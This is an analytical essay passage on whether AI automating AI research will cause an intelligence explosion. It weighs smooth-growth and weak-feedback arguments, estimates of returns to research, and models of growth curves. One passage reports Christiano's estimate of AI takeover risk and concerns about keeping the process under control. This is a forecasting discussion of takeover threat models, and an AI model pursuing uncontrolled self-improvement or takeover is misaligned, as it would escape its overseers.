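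On this model, progress is exponential when research effort keeps growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. AI companies have managed this by hiring more people and spending more on chips, but they can't multiply their staff and budgets indefinitely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and thought this would slow progress, before counting any help from AI. Both helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an intelligence explosion follows soon after AI automates coding, so people who expect smooth progress aren't the only ones who accept this premise.

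Suppose steady progress requires research effort to grow by 50% a year, but from now on human effort can grow by only 10% a year. To make up the difference, AI must make total effort 1.36 times human effort after one year, 1.86 times after two and 4.7 times after five. If AI works almost instantly, the formula for partial automation implies that it does 27% of the research after one year, 46% after two and 79% after five. People inside the company would see AI take over most of their work in five years, but progress would continue at the same rate as before.

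Growth could stay smooth even if automation is real and useful, because a company might need all the extra labour to keep its growth rate constant as problems get harder. A researcher feeling five times as productive is therefore evidence of acceleration only if the problems are no harder than they used to be.

The argument doesn't explain why AI would supply exactly the right amount of labour. If AI did 90% of the research in the fifth year instead of 79%, total effort would be about twice what steady progress requires. If it did 50%, total effort would be less than half the required amount. After full automation, the simplest models produce steady exponential growth only if the returns to research, r, are exactly 1. Ord notes that this is why economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge".

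Supporters can reply that growth doesn't have to be exactly exponential. A growth rate that drifted up or down slightly over several years would still look smooth, and nobody would call it an explosion. An approximate balance would then be enough, which is more plausible, but it still requires two large and poorly understood forces to stay nearly equal while the AI workforce grows many times over. Forecasts of smooth growth should probably have quite wide error bars.

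### What changes of method did to the curve

Supporters also point out that AI has already changed methods several times. Progress used to come mainly from pretraining. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right, and gave models more computing power to think before answering. They also built "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Each of these changes might have caused a break in the curve, but none obviously did. According to the summary of Amodei's February interview, he doesn't really consider reinforcement learning a new paradigm. He thinks computing power, data and an objective that can use more of both matter more than clever methods. On this view, automated research is one more source of improvement, which may arrive just as older ones weaken.

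The record is stronger evidence against jumps than for a constant slope. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd correctly expected all four methods to keep working, and extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026. His figures were too low because progress was steeper than the old trend, as he reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress even more. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

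It isn't clear how much we can learn about automation from these changes anyway. Reinforcement learning made models better, but it didn't by itself give a company millions of extra researchers. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also expected smooth progress until AI could do most of AI research, so the smooth record so far gives them little reason to change their minds.

### Where Christiano and Amodei stand now

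By November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, was among the people most worried about a rapid explosion. He told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

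Christiano's main short-term concern is that automation will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of the labour going into AI research. He also sees "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In context, he is talking about whether people can keep the process under control, so he isn't retracting his argument about curves. An explosion could go through every intermediate stage in under a year. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Debating Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano already suggested that after AI first doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, which would be continuous but nothing like a constant exponential.

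Amodei's position has changed more visibly. Eight months after writing about a smooth increase, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit.

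Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is absurdly small. In his example, six more generations lead to a dangerous level of capability. The waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. A stricter limit could matter a lot more, and could produce a smooth exponential that had nothing to do with the returns to research, because companies or governments would be choosing the growth rate. Anyone who saw such a curve would need to know about the limit before treating the curve as evidence that the feedback is weak or exactly balanced.

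### What a smooth exponential would look like

The rival views don't require jumps either, so the absence of jumps doesn't favor a smooth exponential over them. The views differ on what happens to the growth rate as human effort stops growing quickly and AI does more of the research. On the smooth view, the doubling time of software efficiency stays roughly constant as AI's share of the research rises from half to nearly all. On the rapid view, the doubling time gets much shorter. If the feedback from AI progress to research is weak, the doubling time gets longer, because AI doesn't make up for the slower growth in staff and spending.

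If a company took AI away from its researchers, supporters of a smooth exponential should expect progress to fall well below the old trend, because AI's work had been keeping it there. People who think the feedback is weak should expect a much smaller loss. Such an experiment could show that AI is essential to progress even while the overall growth rate stays the same, which a graph of capabilities couldn't show without a comparison group.

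## The case that the feedback stays weak

Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects the feedback to stay weak, but he still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. He doubts only that AI's help with research can keep progress accelerating.

Sceptics have different reasons for this doubt. Naam thinks the loop is measurably too weak. Others think that automating tasks won't automate research, that the gains will mostly stay within engineering, or that nobody has good enough evidence to expect an explosion. A result that refuted one of these arguments might not refute the others.

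### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam claims that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), in which nine economists affiliated with the Elasticity Institute ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if human staff and computing power stopped growing.

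The loop in their model has three links. Research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the strength of the whole loop:

loop strength = r × c × u

Here r is the returns to research effort, c is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's capabilities index (the ECI) when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Acceleration sustains itself if the product r × c × u is above 1.

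Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. This assumes that better software raises scores as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute. With these values, u must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which adds about 4.5 ECI points. The feedback loop sustains itself only if an AI model that is 4.5 points better doubles research effort again. In the simplest models of full automation, this happens automatically because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Only r matters in those models for that reason. While AI does just part of the research, someone has to measure how much a better model increases research effort.

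The economists made a rough measurement by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to it. The loop strength is then 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, and would need to be about 1.8 times as high to reach 1.

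That is much closer to the threshold than Naam's 5–10 times. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that research needs more than labour. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive multiplies total effort by only the cube root of four, or about 1.6. The table applies this correction to several possible gains over the same 16 points.

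| How much more staff get done | Loop must be this many times stronger, if labour is all of research effort | Loop must be this many times stronger, if labour is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 8 times | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Naam's range is therefore reasonable if AI has made staff two to four times as productive and labour is about a third of the effort. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a plausible estimate that software efficiency, counting the whole development process, improves tenfold a year. Using it in their main calculation raises r to about 2.1 and the loop strength to about 1.2, which is already above the threshold. Forethought also found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. But research effort may now be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would lower r.

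A more serious problem is that the calculation averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If research effort doubled over just the last four ECI points, each point added about 17%, and the loop has recently crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the link is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips.

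### What the November evidence does to the estimate

Naam wrote in September, before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) dates the change to about October 2025.

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a loop too weak to do so still amplifies the growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips. In the economists' model, such a loop eventually multiplies the growth of the ECI by 1/(1 − loop strength). A strength of 0.56 makes progress about 2.3 times as fast, while the strengths of 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's range make it only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

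If AI caused 80% of the doubling, as METR guessed, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast. A steady effect of that size implies a loop strength of about 0.44, and the loop would need to be 2.3 times as strong to sustain itself. If METR's estimate is right, it supports Naam's view that the loop is below the threshold but suggests that he overestimated the gap. He could reply that rapid adoption of a new tool can speed up progress temporarily.

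Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that the field may need better AI just to keep up its present pace. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. If he is right, the huge AI workforce assumed in the rapid view would add much less to progress than its size suggests.

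He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed. The most useful data would show how much more research a company gets done when it switches to a better model without adding staff or chips. If a gain of 4.5 ECI points repeatedly doubled the amount of research done, his argument would fail.

### From delegated tasks to faster progress

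Another objection is that each step in the argument from automation to an intelligence explosion needs its own evidence. Anthropic says that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It says that this trend, taken far enough and with enough compute, points to a system that can design its own successor. This argument goes from delegating tasks to automating them, then to faster progress, and finally to recursive self-improvement. People who expect an explosion add one more step, from recursive self-improvement to the explosion.

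The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, studies how factors other than capability affect the way AI works in practice. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he accepts that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and says that people in these fields have been among the first who have had to consider how to adapt. His emphasis on deployment is a good reason to examine the steps separately.

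People may still do much of the work on a task they delegate to AI. A researcher who asks an AI to write a training script still has to decide whether the script is worth writing, check it, and work out what the result means.

Software engineering shows how much of a gain can disappear between the task and the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's staff estimated that they were about four times as productive, and METR estimated that progress had doubled. These figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to what the company wants.

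Individual output can even rise without any collective progress. Suppose AI lets every researcher in a laboratory prepare ten times as many experiments, but the laboratory's chips can run only as many as before. Each researcher produces far more code and proposals, but the laboratory benefits only if it can now choose better experiments to run.

On this view, people will keep doing the work between tasks, such as choosing questions and noticing when an approach has failed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that tested AI agents on this kind of work. Researchers gave the agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design and run experiments and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents could handle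 the engineering, but they ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that were obviously failing.

The best reply is that AI companies can automate these steps too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is consistent with the conference study, since making a good decision within a project is easier than running a whole project. But it suggests that judgement is improving along with coding.

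The fact that people are still involved in research does not by itself show that the feedback is weak. Under the formula for partial automation, research could be ten times as fast with people still doing a tenth of it. The feedback stays weak only if the human part remains large, perhaps because new human tasks appear as quickly as AI takes over old ones. If the number of hours people spend on each successful research result fell steadily while the results stayed equally valuable, the case for a lasting human bottleneck would be much weaker.

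### Better engineering for the same kind of model

Lambert expects a large part of AI research to be automated. He thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will take over pretraining research within two to three years, at least choosing architectures and data for the current class of models. He also expects agents to improve the software that trains and runs models until it works almost as efficiently as the chips allow. Speed and cost are easy to measure, so an agent can tell whether a change has helped.

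As a result, he expects the cost of a given level of AI to fall nearly exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently. This is strong feedback on cost, but he doesn't expect it to change the nature of the models or produce general superintelligence.

The easy savings should also run out within a few years. After that, Lambert expects further large gains to come from designing chips and models together, which takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" can end. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect software can run only twice as fast. Improving one part of a system also leaves the cost of the other parts unchanged. If two processes each cost $50, making one 100 times cheaper reduces the total from $100 to $50.50, and further improvements to that process can save at most another 50 cents.

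In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that friction grows as companies add agents and compute, and he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Whether this conflicts with his forecast about costs depends on how progress is measured. In the economists' model, each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the ECI, so exponential gains in efficiency would appear as a straight line on the index.

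In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) also thinks the anxious, competitive culture of AI companies amplifies employees' fears about the technology. He points out that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when forecasters expected. These are reasons to be careful about relying on the mood inside these companies, but they aren't evidence about the strength of the feedback loop.

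The strongest reply to Lambert starts from his own forecast. If AI can choose architectures and data, it can already do much of the work that has improved language models so far. Patel's comparison of past datasets and architectures suggests that such well-specified work could account for most of AI research. Automated researchers might then find a new class of models while trying to improve the old one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system trying to raise its benchmark scores that discovers how to learn from far fewer examples while in use.

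AI could also broaden its abilities without any such discovery. Companies already pay experts to build simulated workplaces where models practise tasks such as a cross-border company buyout. invertedpassion argues that AI agents can speed up this process, starting with the interviews in which experts explain their work. Lambert agrees that many of these environments are poor and that this is clearly fixable. Cheaper versions of current models would fit what he already expects. He would have much more reason to change his mind if automated research produced models that learned unfamiliar jobs quickly or were superhuman at valuable work outside mathematics and coding.

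### How much to conclude from thin evidence

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the feedback loop is possible. He told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. He means a very large one, in which progress continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades, even though the chips and most of the data stay fixed. In his example, ten years of progress take six months, a 20-fold speedup.

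Erdil thinks the evidence isn't good enough to be confident in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He could give that estimate without expecting weak feedback. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of automating AI research in time, a 60% chance that the feedback would then sustain itself, and a 60% chance that it would last long enough to produce such a large gain. Multiplying these gives about 14%, even though this person thinks self-sustaining feedback is more likely than not once research is automated.

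Thin evidence mainly makes a forecast depend on the forecaster's starting probability. It also doesn't favour a low probability by itself. One possible starting point is the history of other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This supports a fairly low starting probability, but those technologies couldn't take over the research that improved them, as AI might.

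Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards, though he says this is somewhat uncertain. As it does, he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear relatively quickly.

Erdil isn't especially sceptical compared with earlier forecasters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 that asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Erdil thinks a much more extreme acceleration is about as likely.

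Faster progress at a company that is also buying many more chips would give Erdil little evidence about a feedback loop that is supposed to work without more chips. He would have better evidence if a developer's software efficiency kept doubling more quickly while its chips and outside data stayed roughly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could teach companies something sooner. Companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. If teams with more AI labour made much faster progress on the same number of chips, Erdil would have good reason to raise his estimate.

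## Returns to research and the shape of the growth curve

Erdil asks whether a developer's software would keep improving faster and faster on the same chips. Most people who model an intelligence explosion use one short equation to reduce that question to a comparison between two numbers.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Charles Jones's formula for the growth rate of technology appeared earlier. Multiplying both sides by the level of technology, A, gives the amount of improvement per unit of time:

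dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In AI research, A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. As before, δ is each researcher's productivity, λ allows for duplicated effort and β represents ideas getting harder to find.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers repeat some of each other's work. If β is 1, a fixed-size team's growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. If β is 0.5, it falls by 29% with each doubling.

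Jones was writing about human researchers, whose numbers don't rise automatically when technology improves. Once AI does all the research, they do. If C stands for the stock of chips, then labour is chips times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate under full automation:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The chips and δ stay fixed, so only the last term changes. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows toward zero if λ is smaller. More chips would raise the initial growth rate but wouldn't change which of these happens.

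The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When human research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the gain from extra labour must exactly cancel the loss from ideas becoming harder to find, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. If λ/β is 1.5, efficiency doubles 1.5 times each time effort doubles. Growth therefore accelerates if and only if r is above 1.

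Forethought reaches the same threshold by counting the work each doubling takes. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and there are twice as many automated researchers to do it. In its toy model, r is about 1.7 if the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, and about 0.63 if it takes three times as much.

Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent in the equation for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but his exponent usually differs from the ratio λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.33. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1/3, the ratio is still 1.5, but Ord's exponent is only 1.17, and acceleration takes twice as long. The ratio is easier to estimate from data, but Ord's exponent determines the speed. From here on, r means the ratio.

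### Three curves from one equation

Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.5, which makes β equal to 2/3. The growth rate is then proportional to the cube root of A. Let A start at 1, with a growth rate that would double efficiency every four months if it stayed constant. After t months, the solution is:

pace relative to the start = 1 / (1 − t/17.3)

A = pace³

The pace has doubled after about 8.7 months and is ten times its starting value after about 15.6 months. In the equation, it becomes infinite at about 17.3 months. The table compares this case with r = 1 and r = 0.7, using λ = 1 and the same starting growth rate for all three.

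| Months after full automation | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 1 | Efficiency if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 35 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 15.6 | About 1,000 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 17 | About 170,000 | 19 | 6.7 |
| 24 | No finite value | 64 | 11 |

With r = 1, efficiency keeps doubling every four months. With r = 0.7, the pace of doubling has halved after about 13.5 months, although efficiency is still rising. The three curves are quite close together after six months, and the usual measurement errors might make them hard to tell apart. After a year they are very different.

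Forethought suggests that people might produce something like the steady curve for r = 1 by accident. They could slow research when progress alarmed them and speed it up when progress seemed too slow, as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Hardly anyone thinks software will become infinitely efficient. Ord compares the equation to a model of exponential population growth, which can work well until food or space runs out. Forethought notes that r has to fall eventually and would be zero at the physical limit, where more research could not improve the software.

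Software efficiency could reach its limit before progress speeds up dramatically. In the example, the pace becomes tenfold only when efficiency has risen a thousandfold. If the best possible software for those chips were only 100 times as efficient as at the start, the pace would never exceed 4.6 times its starting level. The closer r is to 1, the more efficiency must rise to produce the same increase in pace. With r = 1.9, the pace is tenfold after about 11 months and a 130-fold efficiency gain. With r = 1.2, it takes about 31 months and a millionfold gain. An estimate of r is therefore not very informative without an estimate of how much efficiency can improve.

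### Estimating r from the past

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and took progress from existing estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved. They then found the values of λ and β that fit both.

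Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it, so fading growth is quite possible in both.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, and used an estimate that software efficiency was tripling each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the weighted growth rate of compute and staff gives an r of about 0.96. This is almost exactly at the threshold for an explosion,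 whereas the paper counts suggest that r is above it.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of division in the calculation that Naam cites, and also get an r of about 1. In a note for METR, two of them call their set of estimates "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a reliable estimate of r only if both rates have been steady for some time, but an intelligence explosion would begin with a sudden rise in research effort. Suppose r is 1 and the growth rate of effort suddenly doubles. Efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so the calculation at first gives 0.5. Something like this may already be happening. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than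 before, a low ratio would not be good evidence of low returns.

Other problems with the data push the estimate in different directions. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that residual connections, which language models use, drew heavily on. OpenAI also builds on academic research. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so Ho and Whitfill think including them would raise the estimate of r. They also had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up the improvement.

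Chan and colleagues point out that the available estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running it. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. Some of the past gains may also have depended on growth in computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

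Forethought gathered estimates of r for a wider range of software. They range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, at 1.1. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of around 4. Forethought advises treating that last figure with great caution.

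The paper's own best guess of r for AI is 1 to 4, after allowing for new abilities and improvements made after training. It lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. For comparison, it cites historical estimates of about 7 for computer hardware. This spread suggests that r varies a lot between technologies, so estimates for other technologies can't settle whether r for AI is above or below 1.

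### From an estimate of r to a date

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

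This calculation may be too cautious in one way, because it starts at today's pace. If millions of automated researchers cut the first doubling to one month, as Forethought thinks possible, the same tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

It may overstate the pace of progress in another respect. A λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model duplicated effort keeps λ at or below 1. With λ reduced to 1 and r unchanged, progress would reach the tenfold pace in about 23 months instead of 17.

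The equation itself may also fail when the research workforce becomes very large. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers within a few years. With enough researchers, the equation predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

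The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the model in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can achieve. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

The usual model also counts copies of an AI, although most people are interested in intelligence. If greater intelligence is worth far more than additional copies, the real returns to research could be higher than estimated. But if intelligence has improved more slowly than efficiency, measuring it directly would lower the estimates.

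For these reasons, Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical work on old data has limited value and that researchers should run experiments. One would vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much past progress came from better data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford to run it at full scale.

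Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much easier step of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers could easily be wrong, but their answers would at least be about current research rather than papers from a decade ago.

This equation assumes that labour is the only input. If research also needs chips for experiments, the effective returns are lower, by a factor of three in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes those chips in its simulations of how many years of progress could happen in one year.

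### Which curves count as an explosion

People who agree on r can still disagree about whether to expect an explosion, because they define "explosion" differently. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the field's vocabulary back to Good and finds that most of the terms were coined once and never used again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first published in July 2026, separates three ideas that people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, even if companies still employ people to do it. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

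Their last definition is much stricter than the usual one, which requires only that years of progress happen in months. Suppose automation cut the doubling time of efficiency from four months to one week, where it then remained. Efficiency would double 52 times a year instead of three, which is about 17 years of progress at the old pace. Most people would call that an explosion, but it doesn't meet the economists' definition because the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

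Cunningham and colleagues also state the threshold more generally, in terms of the percentage by which the rate of improvement, dA/dt, rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In Jones's equation with full automation, this percentage is Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β. The general form allows it to change over time, so progress could accelerate for a while and then fade.

### Why improvement in steps rarely reaches infinity

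In Jones's equation, each improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In reality, each round of this feedback takes time. Ord shows in his August 2026 paper that this generation time makes infinite growth much harder to achieve.

He models progress as a series of trips round the feedback loop, each taking some time and adding some improvement. He proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the improvements add up to an infinite total and the times add up to a finite one, so that infinitely many trips fit in before that date.

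The condition on time is the hard one to meet. If the first trip around the loop takes a month and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two months. If the trips instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

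The curve goes vertical because the time between improvements shrinks, and the improvements themselves don't have to grow. If trip n takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many trips take about 100 months in total. Capability would reach infinity by then even if trip n added only 1/n to it, so that each improvement was smaller than the one before.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind this. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. Chip factories can't keep speeding up like this, but the example shows that a rapid jump depends on each doubling taking less time than the one before.

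The next table uses the r = 1.5 example again, but assumes the steps can't get shorter. The developer deploys improvements only at the end of each three-month loop, so the pace during a loop depends on the software available at its start.

| Month | r = 1.5, no delay | r = 1.5, three-month loop | Steady doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 35 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 15 | 420 | 15 | 13 |
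| 18 | No finite value | 35 | 23 |
| 24 | No finite value | 320 | 64 |
| 36 | No finite value | 3.2 million | 512 |

With the delay, efficiency is finite at every date, but it still outgrows any exponential. It rises by about half in the first loop and 27-fold in the twelfth. The delay also lengthens the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 15.6 months to between 24 and 27. For the first year, the accelerating process is slightly behind the steady exponential, so a smooth first year after full automation wouldn't be strong evidence that growth will stay smooth.

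Ord finds that with a fixed loop, growth still accelerates if r is above 1, but the curve never becomes vertical.

Even without delays, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. The total rate of progress is then proportional to A × log A, which makes A grow as an exponential of an exponential. Models without delays produce this kind of growth only under a very narrow range of assumptions, but it becomes the normal case once each pass through the research loop takes some minimum time.

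Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, partly because of how long training runs take. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that manages its own work, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't improve. He describes a possible explosion in which the loop first gets shorter, so growth accelerates. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential before levelling off as the software nears its limits.

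For example, suppose each loop improves efficiency by 50%. The first loop takes three months, and each later loop is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. Efficiency initially doubles in about five months. After about 28 months the loops stop shrinking, and efficiency then doubles every 12 days. Growth from that point on is a smooth exponential, but it looks like an explosion if the first 28 months are included.

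Ord points out that a measure of intelligence could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and continue this pattern for ever without reaching infinity, although many modellers would conclude that it was heading there. A falling doubling time doesn't show that growth is heading for infinity either, because it can fall towards zero while every loop takes three months and only the gains get larger. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

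He also warns against reading too much into estimates close to the threshold. A small difference in the returns can change the long-run outcome completely, and measurements of AI progress are rough. An r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because returns may change later.

### One history with several shapes

All these curves depend on what A measures. The table describes one imaginary history in five ways. It assumes that the developer uses every efficiency gain to train better models that cost the same to run.

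| Measure | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Exponential |
| Number of copies the chips can run, relative to the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| Points gained on a capabilities index | 0 | 9 | 18 | 27 | Straight line |
| Chance of working for an hour without a mistake | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% | Straight line |
| Average hours before a mistake | 10 | 14 | 25 | 100 | Faster than exponential |

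The first and third rows are consistent because the index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use.

Ord gives a similar example from chess. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, and both descriptions are equally correct.

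Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into an exponential, or an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a true infinity. If efficiency went to infinity at month 17.3, its logarithm would go to infinity in the same month. A finding that growth is faster than exponential therefore depends much more on the choice of scale than a finding that it reaches infinity does.

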